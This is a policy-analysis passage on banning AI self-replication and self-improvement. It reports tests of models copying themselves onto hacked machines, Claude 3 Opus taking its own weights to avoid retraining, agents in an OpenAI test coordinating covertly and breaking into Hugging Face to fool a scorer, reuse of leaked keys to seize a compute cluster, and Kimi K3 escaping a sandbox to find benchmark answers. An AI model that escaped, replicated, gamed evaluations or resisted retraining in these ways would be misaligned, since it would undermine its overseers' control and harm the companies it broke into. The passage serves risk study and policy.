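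An agent could avoid most of the cost by copying only its instructions and tools and paying a company for access to a model. That company could then stop every copy by closing the accounts, if it could identify them.

### Whether people could shut the copies down

In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. It treated these agents as a distinct class of threat and found no decisive barrier to their growing into a large population. The agents could make money through online fraud, buy chips and spread over many hidden sites, so the authorities might fail to find and shut down most of them.

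Later evidence supports parts of this. In tests by Air and colleagues, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take about ten days to detect an intruder. Companies also have trouble planning shutdowns on their own machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that strong AI systems can't be shut off at a single point because they run across many computers. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but these would not reach a copy on a machine OpenAI did not control.

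The known options against a model that had spread worldwide are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined three that a government could in principle carry out alone and quickly: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The pulse and the shutdown would also do great harm to the public.

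A government might not know at first what it was fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it.

Critics of the rogue replication scenario can answer that METR's argument starts too late, because there would be a thousand copies to remove only if someone had failed to stop the first few. Those first copies would be short of money and dependent on chips that are scarce outside data centres. Defenders would also have more chips, and probably better models. This objection is strong for a large closed model but weaker for a small open-weight one, which criminals could release on purpose and supply with money and machines.

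Another reason for doubt is that today's models seem to copy themselves mainly when a situation strongly prompts it. In its June progress report, METR (2026) knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Some models have tried to copy themselves inside such scenarios. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a control group. The AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Training models to pursue longer goals could make them copy themselves with less prompting, because an agent usually gets more done if nobody switches it off.

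### Why copies alone are not a takeover

Computer worms have copied themselves across the internet for decades without gaining control of any government. An AI that did the same might be only a persistent nuisance. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, describes possible harms ranging from "a particularly malignant spam bot" to costly cyberattacks.

To take over, the copies would need another ability, such as hacking critical systems or persuading powerful people to help them. Replication gives them time to develop it. Clymer and colleagues warn that escaped agents could keep improving themselves for months or years before becoming extremely dangerous. But the copies would probably have far fewer chips than a frontier developer, so they would fall behind unless better software alone could sustain rapid progress. Bans on copying and self-improvement therefore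 both matter most if the feedback loop in AI research is strong.

### What the tests have found

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) made the first widely reported claim that existing models could replicate. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai connected two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters, to software that let them run commands. They told each model to replicate itself and counted a trial as a success if it produced a separate, working copy. Meta's model succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The models could also use copying to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of further copies.

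Critics thought this setup was easy because the model already had access to its weights and to a machine that could run them. It did not have to steal, pay for or hide anything. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for a system administrator, so the experiment tested little beyond the installation stage.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group defended its approach by arguing that earlier evaluations had split replication into separate subtasks, whereas its own test required a model to complete the whole process. That is an advantage, since a model can pass every subtask and still fail to combine them. But the model in this test still began with direct access to the target machine.

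RepliBench tests more of the obstacles. It has 20 families of tasks covering four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining money and computers, installing copies, and keeping control of the machines. The tasks, most of which use simulated versions of real services, include opening a cloud account and passing an identity check. The best of seven models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. It failed the identity check and struggled to get past realistic defences around the weights and to set up copies that would last.

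The 50 per cent figure is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would reach it if the attempts were independent. This measure is useful for spotting early warning signs, but a model trying to escape from a guarded company might not get ten attempts. Even success on every task would not prove that a model could replicate. The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench mainly to show when a model cannot replicate, because a model that fails a necessary step probably fails overall.

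*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the Fudan group's 2025 study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Neither shows a model sustaining itself past a realistic series of obstacles, and the review calls the remaining gap "substantial".

The gap has been shrinking, though. On 11 of RepliBench's 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The AI Security Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

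In May 2026, Air and colleagues ran the newest and most complete test with Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. A model had to break into another machine, copy a model onto it and get that copy to respond. The results below exclude attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Refused | Succeeded when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
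| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. However, the researchers had the Claude and GPT models install an open-weight Qwen model rather than copy themselves, because the weights of Claude and GPT stay with their developers. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights, which they did not have to steal.

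Air and colleagues also made the targets easy. Each machine had chips that could run the model, one simple weakness and no layers of defence, and the instructions named the target. They think the main bottleneck on the real internet would be finding machines that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with suitable chips.

They then tested whether copies could make more copies. After a single instruction and with no further human help, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three steps, and the last copy still worked. In repeated trials with a larger Qwen model, later copies succeeded in only 6 to 9 per cent of the attempts they did not refuse. For the population to grow, each copy must make more than one new copy on average before someone removes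 it. At 6 per cent, that takes about 17 attempts on suitable machines, so growth would depend heavily on how many such machines the copies could find.

### The July 2026 episode at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents at once, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR staff and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the totals are more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were trying to do.

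About a third of the tasks in the test were accidentally impossible, and many agents that got one started looking for a way to cheat. On 8 July some of them found they could leave each other messages in a system that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to share tools, hand out assignments and agree on rules for objecting to one another's plans. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

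About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked on 11 July. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. It didn't, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs, but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI first suspected on 20 July that its own agents were involved, according to its technical report. By 23 July the company had shut down its work with that family of internal models and locked down the weights, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

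The episode showed two of the abilities that worry people most, breaking out and coordinating. The agents reached the internet from a sealed environment, used a hacked outside computer as a base and took over parts of another company's systems. But they did not make lasting copies of the model. OpenAI had started every run, and no agents remained after the runs ended.

Some of their gains outlasted them, though. One leading agent passed its notes to a new agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget and carried on the work. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that on 19 July, agents in a separate test found keys that the earlier ones had left in shared storage and used them to gain control of an OpenAI computing cluster. A project can therefore continue from one group of agents to the next without any model copying itself, as long as the developer keeps starting new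 agents. A ban only on copying would not have covered any of this, but ControlAI's rule against breakout would have.

People disagreed about how close the episode came to a takeover. The technology newsletter Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, as feeling that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with the takeover happening through the AI company itself. She fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a "covert, persistent rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running on the company's machines without its knowledge. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Alan Woodward denied that the agents had run amok. The records support Woodward on motive, since the agents were after a test score. That is only partly reassuring, because they still broke into another company.

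The politicians who responded did not focus on self-replication. Senator Sanders cited the attack when he announced his proposed ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

### When a copy is unauthorised

Copying models is an ordinary part of running them. When a chatbot gets more users, cloud software loads its weights onto more machines, then deletes the extra copies when usage falls. Agents also routinely start other agents. METR's investigators used agents that managed large trees of sub-agents, and nobody thought this was dangerous. A ban on all copying would shut down most AI services, so a ban has to rely on the words "without permission" to separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones.

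| Event | New copy of a model's weights | Permission | Under a ban on an AI copying itself without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud software starts ten more copies of a chatbot for the morning rush | Yes | Yes, in advance | Allowed |
| A coding agent starts five sub-agents to search a company's files | Usually no | Yes | Allowed |
| An agent told to keep a service responsive starts more copies of itself | Yes | Perhaps implied by the task | Unclear |
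| The same agent copies itself to stay running, against limits its operator set | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| An agent installs a different, weaker model on a hacked machine | Yes | No | Unclear, since it did not copy itself |
| Agents recruit other running agents for an attack | No | No | Not covered |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports tests on both sides of the line in the middle of this table. It defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of its weights, code and software environment on other machines "without human supervision". In one test, the agent must balance the load on a service, so making copies may be the right thing to do. In a newer test, an automatic process keeps shrinking the service to save resources, and the researchers watch whether the agent copies itself to avoid removal. The copying looks much the same in both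 tests, and it is a problem only when it breaks the operator's limits.

Simpler bans don't cover an AI system that installs a weaker model, and neither does the Beijing scientists' line, which applies only to systems of similar or greater ability. Claude Opus 4.6 would not have crossed that line by installing a Qwen model on a hacked machine. A drafter could close this gap by forbidding AI systems to install any model on a machine without the owner's permission.

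Permission is hard to define too. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. A company could give an agent general permission to make as many copies as its work requires, and a court might then struggle to say which copy went too far. A valid key doesn't prove that a human gave permission either, because the July agents obtained keys that OpenAI's systems accepted.

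*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes deciding in advance when agents may replicate, because they do so too quickly for anyone to approve each case. The law would set a minimum registration requirement for each class of agent, and the organisation using the agents would add its own limits. Every new copy or sub-agent would need an entry linking it to the agent that made it. Without that entry, the software that controls the parent's legally significant dealings would not pass on anything for the new agent. Contracts could also make the responsible person or company liable for what unregistered copies do.

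Registration would replace a vague question about permission with a check for a record. It would work well for companies that want to follow the rules and for agents that need to deal with banks or suppliers. It would do little against a copy that ran on a stolen machine and did not need to sign anything.

### How the copying line compares with the self-improvement line

Copying is easier to define than self-improvement, once it is clear which copies are permitted. The World Economic Forum article says that a good red line should be well-defined and measurable, and should forbid something obviously unacceptable. An unauthorised copy meets both conditions, because it exists at a particular place and almost nobody would defend it. For self-improvement, Clymer and colleagues have to use a hypothetical test to mark the point where agents automate most of a company's research. They ask whether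 the company would lose more by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers, which a judge could not determine by inspecting a machine.

A ban on unauthorised copying would be easier to pass than a ban on self-improvement, because frontier companies use self-improvement every day and legitimate companies have almost no use for unauthorised copying. But it would also change less. The most likely offender would be an escaped model, which no court can punish, or a criminal who already breaks laws against hacking. To have much effect, the ban would need to place duties on developers before a model escaped, such as guarding their weights and recording every copy they run. It would also have to cover copies inside the company, since the rogue deployment that Cotra fears might never leave the company's servers.

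A company that has allowed too much self-improvement can still stop the work while it controls the machines. But if a model has spread to machines that nobody can identify, there may be no way to remove it. That is a good reason to act early on copying, even though copying alone is less dangerous than self-improvement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, Air and colleagues report. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Both companies kept thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

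## Whether these functions track takeover risk better than general capability

Anthropic and OpenAI have both come to treat automated research as a better warning sign than autonomous replication. Legislators could also ignore both functions and limit how capable a system may be overall. A good legal target covers the systems that could lead to a takeover and leaves the others alone. Missing a dangerous system is worse than forbidding a harmless one, since nobody could reverse a takeover. But a rule that forbids a lot of harmless work burdens people every day, and legislators would probably weaken or repeal it.

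### Five cases

Three rules that resemble real proposals illustrate the comparison. An act ban prohibits AI systems from improving other AI systems, including by changing their training code, and from copying themselves without permission. An ability ban prohibits anyone from operating a system that could do either unaided. A general limit prohibits any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, much as the Sanders–Casar bill would.

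Suppose a company trains a small program that can only reorder the instructions AI chips run, so that the same calculation finishes sooner. An AI developer uses it, and its next model trains five per cent faster. The act ban forbids this because one AI system has helped to improve another. The ability ban allows it because the program could not carry out a research project, and the general limit allows it too. Epoch AI warns that its capabilities index may give a highly specialised model a low score even if the model is excellent in its own field. That is a flaw for most purposes, but a low score is right here because a program that only reorders instructions cannot plan anything. Supporters of the act ban could reply that faster training speeds up the cycle in which AI improves AI. But a good engineer might find a five per cent gain, and the program does not get any better at research as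 a result.

Another case is a strong coding agent that can run whole AI research projects but gives poor legal advice and misjudges people. A bank uses it to repair payroll software, while its developer uses it to design the next model. The act ban forbids only the developer's use, while the ability ban forbids both. The general limit probably allows both, because the agent is weak at too many things. Of the five cases, this one is closest to the start of a sudden takeover, and it is the one function bans are meant to address.

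In the third case, a company bars AI tools from its research, hires a thousand more people and buys ten times as many chips. Its researchers produce a model that outperforms people at nearly everything and has goals they did not intend. The act ban does not apply until the model starts to improve or copy itself, which may be too late. The general limit applies as soon as the model exists. So does the ability ban, because a model that good could certainly do AI research.

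The fourth case is a modest model that copies itself, like the 27-billion-parameter one that spread across four countries in Air and colleagues' test. Both function bans cover it, but the general limit does not. It could do expensive damage, but it would need other abilities to take control of anything.

In a final scenario, companies and governments let AI agents do more of their hiring, purchasing, lending and planning each year. Each agent is a little worse than a good human manager but much cheaper. After fifteen years, people decide very little. The act ban never applies, because no agent improves another or makes an unauthorised copy. The general limit might not apply either, because employers will often replace a person with a slightly worse agent that costs a hundredth as much.

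| Case | Could it lead to a takeover? | Act ban | Ability ban | General limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow program that tunes chip code | Very unlikely | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strong coding agent | Yes, if its developer uses it for AI research | Forbidden for AI research, allowed elsewhere | Forbidden everywhere | Probably allowed |
| Very capable model that people built with more chips | Yes | Allowed until it acts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
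| Modest model that copies itself | Unlikely without other abilities | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Widely used agents that gain influence slowly | Possibly, over many years | Allowed | Allowed, unless they also have a forbidden ability | Unclear |

The act ban and the general limit each stop one of the three cases that could plausibly end in a takeover, though not the same one. The ability ban stops two, so it does best on the dangerous cases. But because it forbids systems for what they could do, it also covers the bank's payroll agent. It would make many models that anyone can already download illegal too, because models of that size have copied themselves onto badly protected machines.

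### Why a function might be the better target

A function ban applies to a step toward a sudden takeover, whereas general capability is only a rough sign that a system might be able to take such a step. The most developed version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research done without people, as distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people.

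Their illustration starts with one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which its owner copies 10,000 times. If each copy were worth one researcher working 100 times as fast, the copies would do the work of a million people, day and night. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow them, perhaps greatly, as the growth models of software progress suggest. But even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one.

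Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat recursive self-improvement as the main way one country could gain a decisive lead, which they call a strategic monopoly. They also list it among three ways people could lose control of AI altogether. A rule against it would therefore address both the danger that a government uses AI to dominate its rivals and the danger that an AI escapes everyone's control. A limit on general capability addresses these dangers less directly, because a model can be broadly capable without anyone having started recursive self-improvement.

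A general score can also hide the ability that matters most for takeover risk. Suppose an inspector rates models from 0 to 100 on ten kinds of work, including AI research. One model scores 100 on AI research and 40 on everything else, for an average of 46. Another scores 60 on everything. A limit based on the average would treat the second model as more dangerous, although only the first could start a feedback loop.

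Capping general capability at the human level would also eventually forbid a system that diagnosed illness, taught children and planned deliveries better than people do. A ban on recursive self-improvement would still allow such systems to be sold, although they would improve more slowly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* gives much stronger support for focusing on these functions than for banning them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a moratorium would hold, because militaries want some of the abilities it would forbid and countries could not easily verify one another's compliance. They expect governments to deter each other with the threat of sabotage instead. Advocates of function bans can accept their account of the danger but still have to explain how a ban would hold.

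### Routes that need neither function

The strongest argument against relying on function bans is that a takeover could happen without AI improving AI or making unauthorised copies of itself. People could build a dangerous model by using more chips, or agents could gain influence slowly, as companies and armed forces come to depend on automation until nobody can remove it without a collapse. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists this slow route alongside recursive self-improvement and the deliberate release of agents that copy themselves.

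*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why each step might look reasonable. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because you earn a wage too. If machines do most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

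Politics could change in the same way. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on influencing voters and officials, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this could happen without a sudden jump in ability or a secret plan among the machines, even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked.

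Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop AI from gradually disempowering people. Their account makes general capability look like a better sign of danger than self-improvement or autonomous replication, because machines can replace people in most jobs only if they are good at many different things. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a short chain from AI systems with general capabilities to lost jobs to lost human autonomy. It places most of the remedies late in that chain, in how a society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. A limit on the systems' general capability would act earlier, but it would have to be low enough to forbid many useful products.

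### Whether abilities rise together

If any model that is good at software in general can already do AI research and copy itself, a ban on those abilities would forbid much the same systems as a limit on general capability. The copying tests are some evidence for this, since most of what the models did in them was ordinary system administration. If the abilities do occur together, a developer could not comply with the ban by removing one of them.

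Epoch AI's capabilities index draws on 39 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and computer use. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted mix of scores, chosen to explain as much of the variation between models as possible, accounted for about half of it. Every test had a positive weight in that mix, so a model that did well on science questions tended to do well on programming too.

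In a smaller set of benchmarks, Epoch AI measured how similarly each pair of tests ranked the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different types.

These figures probably overstate how close the link would be for a regulator. Epoch's models come from several years, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises the correlations. An inspector would usually be comparing models from the same year, and their ranking may vary much more from test to test. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts the correlation between computing power and capability above 95 per cent, but a high correlation across models of hugely different sizes does not show which of two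 similar models is more capable.

In a second, smaller pattern in Epoch's scores, some models do better than their general level on long computer tasks and worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because most of the models that fit it best are versions of Anthropic's Claude. It is only on the edge of statistical significance. If it is real, skill at working alone on a computer, which both self-improvement and autonomous replication require, varies partly independently of other skills and depends on what a company chooses to train.

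Epoch's analyst offers two explanations for the general pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Banning a specific ability would cost companies far less in the contingent world, because they could stop paying to train it. The analyst takes the second pattern as a little evidence for the contingent world, and sees stronger evidence in how heavily companies invest in specialised training data.

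The *ADELE technical blog* notes that other studies of language models disagree, with one finding a single general factor and another finding three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes the disagreement to the changing mix of models and to sets of tests too small to cover the full range of mental work. None of these studies establishes whether skill at AI research can be separated from other abilities.

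### Removing one ability from a general model

An experiment can show more than correlations can, because a developer can train a model with and without material on one subject. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with hacking in October 2026. Hacking is not one of the two functions, but a model would need it to spread to machines without their owners' permission. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, the training that follows the main run. Moonshot trained it jointly on exercises from hundreds of subject areas.

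Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot found two sources for this, security material scattered through the general data and security tasks among the exercises. It planned to let anyone download the weights and did not want to advance what freely available models could do, so it removed both sources and kept the general programming work. It tested the resulting model and a version trained without these cuts. Each model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, including one for a rival Chinese model.

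| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts then lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Percentages understate real differences near the top of a test, so the result can also be read as a doubling of the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Before the extra training, K3 had failed two-thirds of them. On either reading, most of the new hacking ability came from training that was not about hacking. The released model still scored 65.7 per cent on a test of general coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, so the cuts cannot have reduced its coding ability much.

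This is a problem for a ban on specific abilities that spares general models. A developer told to remove hacking ability, who did so by leaving out training on hacking, would still have a model that could hack well. The ability to do AI research would probably be harder to remove, because it consists largely of programming, statistics and running experiments, which customers want for other reasons. Self-copying needs even less specialized knowledge.

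The 81 per cent score shows only what one company got from a modest effort, since Moonshot was aiming just to stay behind the best closed models. A stricter law might force a more thorough one. Moonshot removed data, but a developer could also try to train the ability out afterwards. The test was also Moonshot's own and apparently had just 21 tasks, since 90.5, 81, 85.7 and 33.3 per cent all match whole numbers out of 21. If so, the model solved two fewer tasks after the data was removed.

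Kimi K3 itself is evidence in the other direction. In a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, published in July by NIST, the American standards agency, the model attacked a simulated company network and reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2. K3's general results were much closer to the leaders'. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap may be due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A model would learn little hacking this way if the answers contained little of it.

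So one ability can lag far behind the rest, at least for a while. Three months later, more general training had raised the share of Moonshot's hacking tasks that the same model solved from a third to four-fifths. The lag did not guarantee safety in the meantime. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Aguirre's combined test

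Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a target between a single function and general capability. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence, and that systems with only one or two of these are easier to manage. Another chapter, *Engineering the future*, gives examples. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, was highly capable but narrow. A small language model is general but weak and passive. A powerful "oracle" that only answers questions would be general and capable but not autonomous, and Aguirre would allow it with careful management.

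He would enforce this first through liability. A developer whose system had all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company involved. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could escape these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it could guarantee control. Courts could also halt dangerous training before any harm occurred. Aguirre expects most companies to respond by not building such systems. He does not think liability is enough for dangers on this scale, and wants licensing and safety regulation to take over.

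He backs this with two hard limits on computing power: 10^27 operations in total to produce any model's output, and 10^20 operations a second while a system runs. He calls computing power a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and expects to adjust the limits as methods improve.

His test handles several of the five cases well. The chip-code program is narrow, so its maker avoids strict liability. The very capable model falls under the strictest rules if its developer runs it as an agent. The modest model that copies itself is too weak to qualify, but Aguirre adds in a footnote that it would also be wise to forbid systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, so he ends up with function bans as well. The coding agent is harder to classify. It is capable and autonomous, but a court would have to decide whether skill at software makes a system general. On slow loss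 of influence, Aguirre still expects a great many people to lose their jobs to the systems he would permit, and he suggests a universal basic income or a share of assets for everyone.

Autonomy is the weakest part of the test. A buyer could turn a permitted oracle into a banned agent in an afternoon by connecting it to the right software. People can also supply the autonomy themselves. If a hundred engineers asked an oracle for research ideas and implemented whatever it suggested, the oracle would do most of the intellectual work on its successor without acting autonomously.

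Aguirre's speed limit, at least at its starting value, would not stop the recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. A model with a trillion weights needs roughly two trillion operations to produce each fragment of text. If a person thinks at about ten fragments a second, a copy running 100 times faster needs 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and 10,000 copies need 2 × 10^19, which is a fifth of the limit. To prevent recursion with a speed limit alone, a regulator would have to set it much lower, which would also restrict ordinary services with millions of users unless the rule counted each user's session separately.

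### Sudden and gradual takeover

People who expect a sudden takeover have good reason to prefer a ban on AI improving AI. If progress could speed up within months, a limit on general capability might apply too late, because inspectors test finished models. A ban on self-improvement applies earlier, while AI systems are only starting to speed up their own development.

A ban on self-improvement and autonomous replication would do almost nothing to prevent a gradual takeover, because companies could hand decisions to AI agents without violating it. Someone who expects a gradual takeover would want limits on what people may delegate to AI, ways to measure how much influence people still have, and perhaps a limit on general capability.

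An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on this belief. In it, an act ban prevents 70 per cent of takeovers that start with self-improvement, 10 per cent of those by a model that people built, and none of the gradual ones. A general limit, which inspectors can measure only roughly, prevents 40, 60 and 30 per cent respectively.

| | Expects a sudden takeover | Expects a gradual takeover |
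|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk from self-improvement | 80% | 30% |
| Share from a model that people built | 10% | 20% |
| Share from gradual loss of influence | 10% | 50% |
| Risk that an act ban removes | 57% | 23% |
| Risk that a general limit removes | 41% | 39% |
| Risk that both remove together | 75% | 52% |

If the model that people built still carries a fifth of the risk, the act ban does better than the general limit only when self-improvement accounts for more than about 57 per cent of the risk. The last row assumes that the two rules fail independently, which is optimistic because a company that could hide a breach of one could probably hide a breach of the other. Even so, both people would do better with both rules than with either alone, which supports ControlAI's decision to ask for both.

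The likelihood of the gradual route depends partly on whether people would fight it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or political influence usually organise, and their opposition could slow the process, reverse it or turn it into open conflict. The 2026 campaigns to ban superintelligence are some evidence for this, since they began while most people still had their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that economic power can buy political influence, so opposition may weaken just as people need it most.

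If Jedlička is right, the gradual route carries less of the risk than the second reader in the table assumes, which strengthens the case for a function ban. But he also expects the approach of very powerful AI to cause serious upheaval. Governments in the middle of such a conflict might be the least willing to give up AI research that could help them win.

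## Where assisted coding ends and AI improving AI begins

Supporters of a ban on AI improving AI want to stop a system from building its own successor with nobody in charge. Hardly any want to outlaw a tool that completes a programmer's line of code. Most research work at AI companies now falls between the two, so a ban needs a boundary that engineers can recognise before starting a job and that a court would later draw in the same place.

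### From code completion to a successor

Of the AI coding tools, code completion leaves the most work to people. It suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts, changes or ignores them. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that both coding assistants and the more independent agents that followed made programmers more productive. If a programmer is writing code to train an AI model, even one suggested line can make the next model slightly better or cheaper.

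Agents can write training code while a person reviews it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in January, the company's researchers mainly delegated research and infrastructure code to agents. Until June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, the research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. People still chose the priorities and judged the results, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

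AI also tunes the code that runs on the chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent built on the company's Gemini models. The models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the agent bases its next proposals on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of a neural network. This made one kernel, a short routine that a chip runs repeatedly, 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. The agent sped up another common kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5 per cent, and its rule for scheduling jobs recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide. Tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks but takes AlphaEvolve days of automated experiments.

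AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so by May 2025 Google had an AI system improving the training of the model family it was built on. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Anthropic has gone further with chip code. Moving its software to a new make of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but in 2026 Claude got itself running on AMD chips in three days. It wrote or converted almost all the kernels with "basically no human intervention", according to a company video transcribed by the software developer Willison (2026).

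A model can also produce another model's training material or grade its answers. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training, which is meant to make a model honest and safe. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ways to make it safer. The best used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public data, and closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72 per cent.

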